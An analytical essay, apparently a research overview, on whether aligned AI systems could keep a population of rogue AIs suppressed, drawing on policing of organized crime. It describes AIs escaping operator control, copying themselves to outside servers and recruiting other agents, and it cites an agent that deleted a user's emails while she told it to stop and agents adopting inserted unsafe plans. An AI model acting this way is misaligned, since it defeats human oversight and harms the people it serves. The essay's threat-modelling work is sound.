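# Police, Immune Systems and Rogue AI: What Two Long-Running Defences Suggest About Keeping Misaligned AIs Suppressed

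## What is being compared, and what would it mean to keep rogue AIs suppressed?

Police forces and immune systems contain threats without fully eliminating them. Organized crime persists despite regular arrests, and some infections stay in the body for life even though immune cells kill pathogens every day. Still, the hostile population usually stays small enough for the society or the body to keep functioning. If most AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend and some do not, can the majority similarly keep the rest suppressed indefinitely?

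The answer affects decisions AI companies are making now. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees the need for defences against other AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In the passage, which Willison (2026) quoted in September, Pachocki included protection "against rogue agents in real time" among the tasks of aligned AI, and added that the argument must not become an excuse for recklessness. This argument holds only to the extent that aligned AIs can keep rogue ones suppressed.

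### The terms

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts on goals its developers and operators did not authorise and runs outside their control. This excludes misuse, since a system that writes fraudulent emails for a fraudster is doing what its operator wants. It also excludes a system that misbehaves but stops when its operator switches it off. A usable test of being outside control is whether humans have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The test comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

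Other writers define rogue AI differently. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) applied the phrase to an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools, rather than only answering questions) that deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while she told it to stop. Under the narrower definition used here, that agent counts only if she could not shut it down. Bengio's 2023 post *How Rogue AIs may Arise* used "potentially rogue" only for autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. Including catastrophe in the definition would assume an answer to the question of whether the harm stays bounded.

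The aligned majority is the larger share of AI systems, the ones that act as the people responsible for them intend. "Larger" can mean more running copies or more computing power, and the group with more copies can have less computing power. Aligned AIs also take on their owners' obligations. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that the people and companies behind a defensive AI have to obey the law, so in practice their AI could not operate outside it either.

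Suppression means keeping the rogue population small and its harm bounded without removing it entirely. Elimination means reducing that population to zero, so that none are left to regrow. Neither term corresponds exactly to "loss of control", the usual phrase in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on the distinction between those two cases. Under suppression, each rogue AI stays outside anyone's control until defenders catch it, but society as a whole stays in control. That makes sense only if control comes in degrees. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), loss of control is better understood as varying in severity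 and in time, though the early AI safety literature mostly treated it as a single threshold.

### Why a population is a different problem

Much of the older worry about AI concerns a single system that becomes more capable than everything opposing it, in which case one defeat for the defenders may be decisive. With many rogue AIs, none of them overwhelming, the outcome depends on rates rather than on whether defenders catch any particular one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both cases, with scenarios that range from a single AI system to many. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), places the case of many rogue AIs in open environments such as the public internet, where agents interact without a central authority and no single organisation's controls cover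 the whole environment.

A population of rogue AIs can also have mixed aims. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario built on *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs, of which 70% try to earn income, 20% wage cyberwarfare, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. These shares are invented, but they show why counting rogue AIs is not enough to judge whether they are suppressed. The destructive 3% would be 3,000 AIs, and if one of them could do irreparable damage, even a small population would not count as suppressed. Participants in the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* disagreed on this point. One held that heavily outmatched AIs could be kept at bay, while others held that defences against some weapons cannot be allowed to fail even once.

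### The two precedents

The first precedent is the state's fight against criminal and terrorist networks. A state has police, courts, prisons, tax revenue and, in the last resort, an army. The networks have a small fraction of those resources, yet they persist. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) proposes both insurgents and bacteria as analogies for AI populations. It describes insurgencies as small groups of strategic actors inside a much larger population, and their effectiveness depends partly on staying hidden in it.

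The immune system is the second defence. An infection usually begins with a few invaders in a body that already has a vast number of defending cells and can make more. Pathogens persist too, some because new ones keep arriving from other hosts and some because they survive inside the body.

### Influx, replication and removal

A simple population model puts the two precedents and the AI case into the same terms. Let N be the number of rogue AIs running at a given time. Influx, written i, is the number of new rogue AIs that appear each week from outside the existing rogue population, for instance because training went wrong or because someone released one on purpose. The replication rate, b, is the number of further rogue AIs that each existing one produces per week. The removal rate, d, measures how fast defenders take them out. It applies continuously, so at d = 0.7 about half of any group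 is gone after a week. Then:

change in N per week = i + bN − dN

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a growth equation from ecology to rogue AIs, counting only active systems that can help to add others. A stolen copy of a model doesn't count until it is running, and a controller and its subagents count as one. New rogue AIs can come from stolen credentials for a commercial model, from hacked computers that run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), from a model that copies itself to an outside server, or from the recruitment of an AI that is already running. The number falls when agents exhaust their computing budget, when they lose access, or when a defender detects them and shuts them down.

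An aligned AI that a rogue one wins over therefore counts towards b, not i. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of epidemics to draw much the same distinction between an agent that goes wrong by itself and one that adopts another's unsafe plan. The study tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. Agents carried out prohibited actions 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40–95% of the time when the researchers inserted a half-finished unsafe plan into their working context. So influx can be low while the conditions for fast replication are already present. The experiment doesn't give a value for b, because it did not let a plan spread from agent to agent unaided, or for i, because its sample is too small to show how often agents go wrong by themselves.

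The population stops changing when additions equal losses, that is when i + bN = dN. Rearranged, this gives a settled level of

N = i / (d − b)

provided that d is larger than b. If b is larger, rogue AIs multiply faster than defenders remove them and the population grows exponentially. The table takes an influx of 5 a week and a replication rate of 0.2 and varies only the removal rate. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

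| Removal rate d | d − b | Rogue population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | settles at 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | settles at 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | settles at 100 |
| 0.225 | 0.025 | settles at 200 |
| 0.2 | 0 | grows by 5 a week without limit |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | grows exponentially, soon doubling about every seven weeks |

Halving the gap between d and b doubles the population, wherever the gap starts. Far from the threshold, removal has to fall substantially, from 0.7 to 0.45, for the population to go from 10 to 20. Close to the threshold, a fall from 0.25 to 0.225 takes the population from 100 to 200, so a tenth of the decline in removal adds ten times as many rogue AIs. A defence that looks adequate may therefore be one modest setback away from failing, and defenders can learn little about this risk from the current population size unless they also know the influx.

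They might not notice the failure quickly, either. Suppose the population is 10. If removal drops to 0.25, the population grows by 4.5 a week at first and eventually levels off near 100. If removal drops to 0.1, the population grows by 6 a week at first and never levels off. After four weeks the counts are about 26 and 40, which a defender with imperfect detection could easily confuse. After a year they are about 93 and 10,800.

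Removal alone cannot eliminate rogue AIs, because the settled population stays above zero as long as i does, however high d is. The influx must also stop, and even then the remaining rogue AIs take time to clear. With no newcomers, a population of 100 takes about 92 weeks to shrink to one if d is 0.25, and a population of 10 takes under five weeks if d is 0.7. If b exceeds d, stopping the influx achieves nothing while any rogue AI survives, because the population regrows from the survivors. Suppression is less demanding than elimination because it can tolerate a steady influx, and halving that influx halves the settled population.

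The formula does not include the size of the aligned majority. A majority helps only to the extent that it raises d or lowers b or i, and it may do none of these. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), the record of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows no removal of attackers. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's monitoring, which raised no alert until 19 July.

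The formula also treats the three rates as fixed, but the replication rate may depend on the number of agents. Crawley and Tanaka's own equation has no influx term. In it, a population of agents that work separately grows if each agent's chance of adding others is high enough, regardless of how many agents there are. If the agents cooperate, their joint chance of success rises with their number, so groups below a critical size die out and larger ones grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In one worked example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they would decline. A group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow.

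When new rogue AIs keep arriving, cooperation makes the margin between d and b even more important. As a rough model, suppose that b starts at 0.2 and increases linearly with N. If i is 5 and d is 0.25, the population has no settled level once b rises by more than 0.0125 for every hundred rogue AIs, and the steady arrival of newcomers then carries it past the point of takeoff. If d is 0.7, b would have to rise a hundred times as steeply for this to happen.

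It is unclear how much weight to put on this. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group is no easier to detect and that there are always enough computers to hijack, both of which make takeoff more likely. They do not claim that any existing population is near its threshold. The published data they found on groups of agents doing security-related tasks cover at most 16 agents, whereas OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

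The influx of rogue AIs may not be steady either. One objection in the *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* discussion was that AIs are far more alike than people are, so different systems would become misaligned for the same reason. Many AIs would then go rogue at once, and because they would previously have been defenders, the rate of removal would fall at the same time.

### What an analogy can establish

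*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the logical form of an argument by analogy: B has some property C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, therefore A has C. Here B is a state or an immune system, A is the aligned majority of AIs, and C is the ability to keep a persistent enemy suppressed. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, where "relevant" means relevant to C. The comparison with the immune system therefore depends on whether the things that keep removal ahead of replication in the body have counterparts among AIs, not on whether AIs resemble white blood cells in general.

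The precedents of police and immune systems refute the general claim that a defender who leaves any enemy alive must eventually lose, because states and bodies have lasted a long time with enemies inside them. Anyone who makes that claim about AI has to explain what makes AI different, and there may be a good explanation. The precedents also help identify the conditions for success, because when police or immune systems fail, the failure can show which condition was no longer met.

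None of this gives a probability that an aligned majority would succeed. Two kinds of defence are too few to give a frequency, and they are a biased sample, because states and species whose defences failed badly enough no longer exist. More importantly, i, b and d for rogue AIs depend on facts about models, computers and the people who run them, which arrest records and antibody counts do not measure. Estimating i, b and d takes experiments on AI systems, such as the tests Crawley and Tanaka propose of how well agents break into computers as the number of agents grows.

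## Why do states never eliminate organized crime?

Europe scores lower for organized crime than any continent except Oceania, yet criminal groups have steadily expanded their presence there since 2021, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Global Organized Crime Index Continental Overview Europe* (2026). The worldwide edition, the *Global Organized Crime Index 2025*, rates 193 countries from 1 to 10 on criminal markets, criminal groups and resilience, meaning a state's capacity to resist organized crime. The world averages are 4.91 for markets, 5.25 for groups and 4.78 for resilience. Only 46 countries combine low crime with high resilience, while 66 have high crime and low resilience. Another nine, all major economies with highly developed trade infrastructure, score high on both. Strong institutions help, but the correlation between crime and resilience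 is a modest −0.44. The scores rest on expert judgement, so they are better for comparing countries than for measuring small changes.

In the population model, some causes of this persistence limit how fast states remove criminals, and others increase how fast new criminals replace them.

### Why a state stops short of zero

Policing costs money, and each further reduction in crime usually costs more than the last. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. In his model the state chooses the probability of conviction, p, and the severity of punishment, f, to minimise its total loss:

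L = D(O) + C(p, O) + s·p·f·O

O is the number of offences, which falls as p or f rises. D is the harm from offences minus what offenders gain. C is the cost of police and courts. The last term is the loss from punishing the fraction p of offences that end in conviction, where s converts the offender's suffering into a loss to society. For a fine, s is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison, s is above one, because taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings.

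Minimizing the total cost of crime and its control normally leaves some crime, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a town with no police would suffer 1,000 burglaries a year at $10,000 each, and spending E million dollars on police cuts the number to 1,000/(1 + E), which never reaches zero. If we ignore the cost of punishment, the town does best to spend about $2.2 million, which leaves 316 burglaries and a total cost of $5.3 million in policing and burglary losses. Halving the remaining burglaries would require a police budget of $5.3 million and raise the total cost to $6.9 million. If each burglary did ten times the damage, the best budget would rise to $9 million, and 100 burglaries would still remain.

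A small chance of a severe punishment costs less to arrange than a large chance of a mild one, but it may deter less crime. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Stigler (1974) added in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, that severe penalties for small crimes remove the reason not to commit larger ones, since a thief who loses a hand for stealing five dollars may as well take $5,000.

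Stigler thought that few crimes could escape an expensive enough investigation, but that societies would come close to paying for one only when the crime was enormously important. So his theory allows states to tolerate some threats less than others. It is also a theory of what states should do, and real budgets may be far from the optimum. Organized criminal groups, unlike burglars, respond to the police by hiring, moving, fighting and bribing, and the theory covers little of this.

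### Customers pay for replacements

Unlike a burglar, an arrested drug dealer leaves behind customers whom someone else can earn money by serving. In Becker's figures for the United States in 1965, spending on illegal goods and services, mainly gambling, made up $8.1 billion of the $14.9 billion direct cost of crime. Demand for drugs has not shrunk since. The 2025 Index cites a United Nations estimate that 316 million people used drugs in 2023, 28% more than a decade earlier.

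Stigler treated professional criminals as people who choose an occupation by comparing the pay with the risks. If police make dealing riskier, dealers need higher pay to stay in it, so the price of the drug rises. If the price rises by 20% and customers buy 10% less, their total spending goes up by 8%, which gives the trade more money to attract replacements. If customers cut back by a larger percentage than the price rises, enforcement shrinks the trade. In Mexico, the pay is clearly enough to attract recruits. Entry-level work for a cartel pays at least 50% more than the minimum wage, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

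The same distinction matters for rogue AIs. Shutting down an AI that sells a service people want would leave paying customers for another to serve, but shutting down one that runs on stolen computing time would not.

### How Mexican cartels outgrow their losses

The most detailed attempt to measure replacement is by Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, which the journal *Science* published. Their model tracks 150 cartels with one equation each:

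change in members per week = recruits − arrests − deaths in fights with other cartels − dropouts

Recruitment is proportional to a cartel's size. Arrests total about 110 a week across all cartels, however large they grow, and are divided among them in proportion to size. Deaths depend on the sizes of both rivals and on how many Mexican states they fight in. Dropouts increase with the square of a cartel's size, on the assumption that large groups are harder to hold together.

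Nobody has a list of cartel members, so the researchers estimated their number from the cartels' losses. They took Mexico's records of homicides, missing persons and imprisonments from 2012 to 2022, assumed that cartel members made up 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the imprisoned, and looked for the cartel sizes and recruitment rates that best reproduced those losses. They estimated that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, with a range of 160,000 to 185,000 for 2022. The 2022 figure would make the cartels together Mexico's fifth-largest employer. By their estimate, about 285,000 people had belonged to a cartel at some point in the decade, and by 2022 18% of them were dead and 20% were in prison. Prieto-Curiel has since raised the membership estimate to about 183,000, according to the Latin Times.

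In 2021, by this estimate, the cartels recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 to conflict and 5,700 to arrest, and grew by roughly 7,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's best-known claim, that the cartels would collapse unless they recruited at least 350 to 370 people a week. They lost 12,200 people that year, or about 235 a week, so 235 recruits a week would have kept membership steady. The figure of 350 to 370 is close to the number they recruited each week.

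In the population model's terms, recruitment by existing members counts as replication, and the cartel model has no separate influx. In 2022 the cartels recruited about 2.1 people per thousand members each week. Police removed about 0.6 per thousand and rival cartels killed about 0.7, so the state was not the main cause of loss. Because the number of arrests is fixed, each member's weekly risk of arrest fell by about a third as the cartels grew from 115,000 to 175,000 members. This is enforcement swamping, in which each offender's risk falls because offenders outgrow a fixed capacity to punish.

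A version of the model with a single cartel shows how much this matters. Let C be its size, ρ its recruitment rate, η the fixed number of arrests and ω the dropout coefficient. Then

change in C per week = ρC − η − ωC²

If η is greater than ρ²/4ω, this is negative at every size and the cartel shrinks to nothing. Because ρ is squared, a 10% rise in recruitment means police need 21% more arrests to be sure of eliminating the cartel. If η is below that level, the same police force can still eliminate a small cartel, but not one that has passed a critical size, which grows until dropouts balance recruitment.

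The researchers used the full model to project what would happen by 2027 under different policies. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Scenario | Weekly deaths, against 2022 | Members, against 2022 | Weekly deaths, against trend | Members, against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | +40% | +26% | – | – |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% | −23% | −16% |
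| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% | −46% | −29% |

In the model, doubling arrests prevents nearly a quarter of the deaths that would occur with no new policy. The paper's abstract describes more arrests as leading to a rise in homicides and cartel membership, but this is a rise only compared with 2022. Part of the advantage of halving recruitment comes from the choice of scenarios, since it keeps about 190 people a week out of the cartels, while doubling arrests removes another 110. The model does not cover how a government could halve recruitment or what it would cost. It also leaves out wages and customers, so it cannot show whether cartels would respond by offering more pay.

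Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, asked why a government could not do both, which in the model works better than either alone. He also argued that the number of cartel members cannot be worked out from the data. Losses can be used to estimate roughly how many people cartels must recruit, but cartels with 100,000 members recruiting at 1% and cartels with 50,000 recruiting at 2% both gain 1,000 people. He considered the 2012 figure of 115,000 members a guess, along with the 10% and 5% shares. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested other values for these shares, but only enough to change the ten-year totals of about 50,000 deaths and 55,000 arrests by 10,000 either way.

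The one outside check is a July 2023 figure from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which put the two largest cartels at more than 44,800 people. The model's figure for its own top two is about 46,900. This makes the model's total more plausible but doesn't test its projections. The safest finding seems to be that arrests on the current scale fall well short of recruitment, but how much a given policy would change that is much less certain.

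### Pressure in one place moves the trade to another

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, tested what happens when local authorities crack down on traffickers. Governments tend to send police where violence is already rising, so a simple comparison would make policing look harmful even if it helped. Dell therefore compared towns where the National Action Party (PAN), which led the campaign against traffickers, narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. When an election is close enough, the winner is nearly a matter of chance, so the two sets of towns should otherwise be alike. *Does cracking down on drug trafficking organization inadvertently cause violence to increase?* applies this design to 152 elections, 72 won by the PAN and 80 lost. The two sets of towns had similar road density and distance from the United States.

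Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow PAN victories. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a town, and that rivals then tried to take it from them.

Dell also studied where the drugs went. She modelled Mexico's roads as a network in which traffickers take the shortest route from where drugs originate to where they leave the country. When the PAN narrowly wins a town, the model removes the roads through it and reroutes traffickers along the next-shortest route. Traffic did shift towards these alternative routes, and violence increased along them. The mayors had made trafficking through their own towns harder, but much of the effect was to move the problem to neighbouring towns.

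This shows that a town can't judge a crackdown only by what happens on its own streets, nor can a state judge one only by what happens within its borders. Crackdowns may still reduce the total trade, since a longer route costs more and may deter some shipments.

Criminal trade can also shift from one product to another. The score for heroin in the Global Organized Crime Index has fallen, partly because of disrupted production in Afghanistan, while the score for synthetic drugs rose from 4.62 in 2021 to 5.14 in 2025. Producers can make synthetic drugs in laboratories near their customers, using chemicals that are legal to buy, so governments have no growing region to target.

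### Removing leaders

Cartel leaders are harder to replace than drivers or lookouts, so arresting them could do more to weaken a cartel, but it can also increase violence. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles, Díaz-Cayeros and colleagues, 2015) compared places where the government had captured or killed a leader with places that had followed a similar course until then. After a leader was removed, violence between traffickers increased, mostly within the first six months, and homicides in the general population rose for longer. Removing lieutenants, the next rank down, seemed to raise violence only in places on the trafficking network.

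When a cartel loses its leader, deputies can fight over the succession while rivals see a chance to take territory. Local cells that no longer answer to anyone can turn to kidnapping and extortion for income. Agreements between cartels may also lapse when the people who made them are gone.

Splitting a group creates more possible fights even if nobody joins or leaves. In the model by Prieto-Curiel and colleagues, deaths come only from fights between different cartels, so there would be none if all members belonged to one cartel. If the same members were split equally among n cartels, all equally hostile to one another, deaths would be proportional to 1 − 1/n. Going from one cartel to two would have the largest effect, and going from two to four would increase deaths by half. The paper's projections do not test this, because they keep the number of cartels at 150 throughout.

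More killing between cartels also reduces their membership, so a government can shrink the cartels while increasing the harm they do. Suppression requires keeping both membership and harm low. Whether removing leaders is worthwhile depends on what happens after the first months of fighting, and the evidence from Mexico is not encouraging. The country had fewer than 9,000 murders in 2007, when the campaign was new, and nearly 36,000 in 2021. Many other things changed in those years, so the campaign cannot explain the whole increase.

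### Protection and dispute settlement

Someone who trades illegally cannot sue a supplier who cheats or call the police about a robbery. Thomas Schelling, in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1971), concluded that this makes illegal businesses ideal targets for extortion, and that extorting them is the main business of organized crime. Diego Gambetta, in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), put more weight on the service the Mafia provides. In his account, it sells protection to legal and illegal traders who trust neither the state nor one another, and for many of them the protection is worth the price.

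Peter Reuter's *Disorganized Crime* (1983) studied illegal gambling and loansharking in New York and found many small competing businesses rather than a Mafia monopoly, though the Mafia's reputation for violence let it settle disputes among them. The worldwide scores in the 2025 Index are consistent with this finding. Loose criminal networks score 5.67, while mafia-style groups, which have a name and a recognised leadership, score only 3.95.

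What a state should do depends on whether Schelling or Gambetta is right. If protection is mostly extortion, its victims want to be rid of it and may testify once they are safe. If it is mostly a real service, arresting the protector leaves a demand that another group can meet, and the state has to offer usable courts and police instead. It can offer these to a shopkeeper, but not to a heroin dealer unless it legalises the trade. Prohibition therefore creates some of the demand for protection that sustains these groups.

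Customers and neighbours have reasons to stay silent as well. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) found that entire communities rely on criminal networks for income, goods or services. That dependence makes illegal activity seem normal and people less willing to report it. Police then learn about fewer crimes, so the removal rate falls even if no one has bribed or threatened an officer.

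### Corruption of officials

Criminal groups also pay the people who are supposed to stop them. Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) examined how pay could keep officials honest. In a simplified version of their model, an official who takes a bribe has a probability p of losing both the bribe and the job. The official does better by staying honest only if the job is worth more than their next-best option by at least (1 − p)/p times the bribe. This difference must at least equal the bribe if the chance of detection is one in two, and must be at least nine times the bribe if the chance is one in ten.

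The state is also at a disadvantage because it must pay the premium to every official who could let a shipment through, while traffickers need to bribe only one. The state often does better to raise p, but that requires investigators who have not been bribed themselves. According to Europol, criminals increasingly use corruption to gain access to digital systems, and brokers now arrange the corruption as a service.

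The Global Organized Crime Index ranks officials who take part in organized crime or protect it as the most pervasive type of criminal actor. Their score rose from 5.76 in 2021 to 6.04 in 2025. Their influence has a correlation of −0.80 with countries' resilience to organized crime, stronger than for any other type. Part of this correlation may come from the method, since an expert who thinks officials are corrupt will probably give the courts a low mark too. Over time, corrupt officials lost influence where courts, crime prevention and support for victims and witnesses improved. Improvements in law enforcement alone had no statistically significant effect, as one would expect if the police are among those taking bribes.

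Criminal groups can use violence to replace or reinforce a bribe, and officials who refuse money may still give in to threats. In the run-up to Mexico's 2021 elections, at least 23 candidates were murdered, according to *Violence as Strategy* (2026).

Corruption does not always lead to more violence. While the Institutional Revolutionary Party governed Mexico, from 1929 to 2000, senior officials extorted money from traffickers and protected them, in arrangements that London Politica describes as stable and predictable. Weir writes in *Double Fragmentation and Bleeding Democracy* that the drug trade was centralised before the party lost its dominance. A low murder rate can therefore mean either that the state has suppressed organized crime or that it has made a deal with it.

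### Rights and due process

Police could arrest far more criminals if they did not need evidence. Stigler noted that an enforcement agency could easily catch most guilty people if nobody limited how often it charged and convicted the innocent. Warrants, rules of evidence and the right to a defence reduce the number of convictions possible on a given budget.

They also protect the deterrent. People are deterred by the extra risk of punishment that comes from committing a crime. If police convict 30% of the guilty and nobody else, that extra risk is 30 percentage points. If they round up suspects and convict 40% of the guilty but also 20% of the innocent people in the same neighbourhood, the extra risk falls to 20 points. More people are punished, but residents have less reason to obey the law. Stigler counted lost confidence in the authorities as a further harm, and witnesses who do not trust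 the police are unlikely to help them.

Governments with fewer legal restraints do not appear to control organized crime better on average. The Institute for Security Studies' *2025 index reveals surging organised crime and weakening defences across Africa* reports a correlation of 0.81 between democracy and resilience to organized crime across African countries. It also reports that authoritarian states tend either to embrace organized crime or to suppress it with violent crackdowns. Democracy may not be the cause of the greater resilience, since democracies may also be richer or more peaceful. A particular crackdown might also still work, at least for a time.

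## When have states pushed criminal and terrorist groups down, and what made the difference?

Organized crime as a whole persists, but states have often ended particular groups. The broadest count of such endings is in *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a study for the research institute RAND. It lists 648 terrorist groups active at some point between 1968 and 2006, of which 404 had ended by 2006 and 244 still existed.

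Jones and Libicki counted a group as ended once it stopped existing or stopped using terrorism, and assigned each ending one main cause. "Policing" means police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members. "Politics" means members turned to nonviolent methods, with or without a peace agreement. "Victory" means the group got what it wanted, even if its attacks did little to bring that about. Members of groups that "splintered" continued terrorism under another name, so the study's headline percentages exclude those groups. The last column below includes them.

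| Main cause of ending | Groups | Share, without splintering | Share of all endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% | 28% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| Splintering | 136 | – | 34% |

Police ended 107 of the 648 groups and presumably pursued nearly all of them, so their success rate was about one in six, not 40%.

Policing often worked against groups with fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones. The Mexican cartel model has a similar threshold. Nearly two-thirds of the terrorist groups had fewer than 100 members. The United Freedom Front, which claimed about ten bombings around New York in the early 1980s, had seven known members, and police arrested them all. It had no customers to attract replacements. Military force worked better against groups strong enough to fight an insurgency, accounting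 for 25% of their endings.

The coding has several weaknesses. Most groups end for a mixture of reasons, and Jones and Libicki acknowledge that pressure from the police can push a group into politics. Their main source recorded only international attacks until 1998, so it probably missed many groups that operated within one country. An ending can also turn out to be temporary. They chose their case studies from groups that had ended, and one was al-Qaeda in Iraq, whose successor, the Islamic State, captured Mosul in 2014.

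Later researchers have disagreed about parts of this picture. Audrey Kurth Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) found that only a minority of groups ever negotiated over their fundamental demands. This fits the 43% that Jones and Libicki attributed to politics only because they included small groups that gave up violence without negotiating. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found little benefit in arresting or killing leaders, especially against large, old or religious groups. Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that groups that lost their leaders were significantly more likely to end, especially when they were young, so both results favour acting early.

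### How the same police force can face high or low crime

Enforcement swamping lowers each cartel member's risk of arrest as the cartels grow. It can also determine whether people offend at all. Kleiman (2005) used the example of a car park to explain this in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Department of Justice.

Each day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and parking free in spaces meant for shoppers, where a ticket costs $30. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, so the expected cost is only $3 and they keep doing it. If they all park legally, anyone who breaks the rule would certainly get a ticket and pay $20 more than for legal parking. Both situations are stable, even though the drivers, fine and attendant are the same.

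The tipping point between them is easy to find. With V illegal parkers, where V is at least 100, each expects to pay

$30 × 100/V = $3,000/V

which is less than $10 whenever V is above 300. Above 300, illegal parking pays and attracts more drivers. Below 300, it loses money and they give it up. Three extra attendants would raise the expected cost for 1,000 offenders to $12, enough to start emptying the spaces. Once fewer than 300 offenders remained, the original attendant could manage alone, so a temporary increase in enforcement can have a permanent effect.

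The attendant can do this without help. Suppose she divides the drivers into ten groups of 100 by number plate and announces that she will ticket every offender in the first group before anyone else. Drivers in that group are now sure to be fined $30 if they park illegally, so they pay the $10 instead. She then turns to the second group, while the first keeps complying because she would still ticket its members first. If each group takes a week to learn, all 1,000 drivers park legally after ten weeks. Spreading the same number of tickets evenly over all the drivers would not have changed their behaviour.

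The first group has to be small enough, though. If she had started with 400 drivers, each would have expected to pay only $7.50 and would have kept parking illegally. She also has to let the later groups off lightly for weeks, which a police chief might find hard to defend. Kleiman called this approach dynamic concentration in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), and reported that he and Beau Kilmer had proved a general version of the result under fairly weak assumptions about behaviour.

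Real offenders are often impulsive and badly informed, as Kleiman stressed, so they may not notice a change in risk unless someone tells them. He therefore recommended announcing threats in advance, but only those the police could carry out, because a failed bluff makes the next warning less believable.

The low-crime state is also vulnerable to coordination. If more than 300 commuters broke the rule on the same day, they would swamp the attendant again. Kleiman thought this unlikely without a meeting or a conspiracy. Copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily, since they could reach the same decision independently. Deterrence also requires offenders who want to avoid the punishment, as most drivers do but some rogue AIs may not.

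### Focused deterrence

Police have tried something close to Kleiman's method on street gangs. In focused deterrence, the authorities select a small number of high-risk people or groups and tell them directly which conduct will bring a crackdown. The review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* treats this explicit, personal warning as a key element of the approach. Social workers and local residents usually take part too, offering help to those who want to stop. The best-known example is Boston's Operation Ceasefire in the 1990s. Police warned gangs that they would crack down on the whole gang if one member committed a shooting, which gave the other members a reason to restrain him.

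*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026), the newest systematic review, covers 50 controlled evaluations. Crime fell by an average of 23% relative to the comparison groups, and by 16% in the nine randomized experiments. Programmes aimed at gun violence by gangs and similar groups had the largest effects.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide to a typical programme's effect. Cities tend to start these programmes after an unusually violent period, when violence might have fallen anyway, and randomization removes that bias. The reduction is still useful for a method that relies on redirecting existing police. Braga and colleagues also found that the programmes were persistently difficult to run as designed and to sustain. They measured crime, so a programme can succeed by that measure while the gangs it targets continue to exist.

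### Punishing the worst conduct hardest

Conditional repression applies the same idea to groups that can fight the state. Benjamin Lessing notes in his book *Making Peace in Drug Wars* that most traffickers avoid the police instead of attacking them. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, Lessing (2014) argued that the cartels that do attack usually aim to intimidate officials into accepting smaller bribes. A crackdown lets corrupt officials charge more, which makes intimidation more valuable. A cartel will then fight if it saves more on bribes than it loses through the extra repression its violence attracts.

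Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose intimidation saves a cartel $5 million a year in bribes. Repression costs the cartel $10 million if it stays quiet and $12 million if it attacks police, so violence is worth the extra $2 million. If the state doubles repression for everyone, the costs become $20 million and $24 million. Violence now costs an extra $4 million, which is still less than it saves, even before bribes go up. If the state instead leaves the cost for quiet cartels at $10 million and raises it to $20 million for violent ones, violence costs an extra $10 million and the cartel does better to hide. The difference between the two costs is what deters violence, and a state can increase it without becoming harsher overall.

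Lessing compared Mexico with Rio de Janeiro. After 2006 Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, pursued all cartels equally, and violence between cartels and the state rose ninefold. Rio's police killed 1,330 civilians in 2007, and the following year Rio began its "pacification" programme. Officials announced in advance which slum they would occupy, so traffickers could flee or disarm, and the police who stayed there focused more on violence than on drug dealing. By 2012 violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68%.

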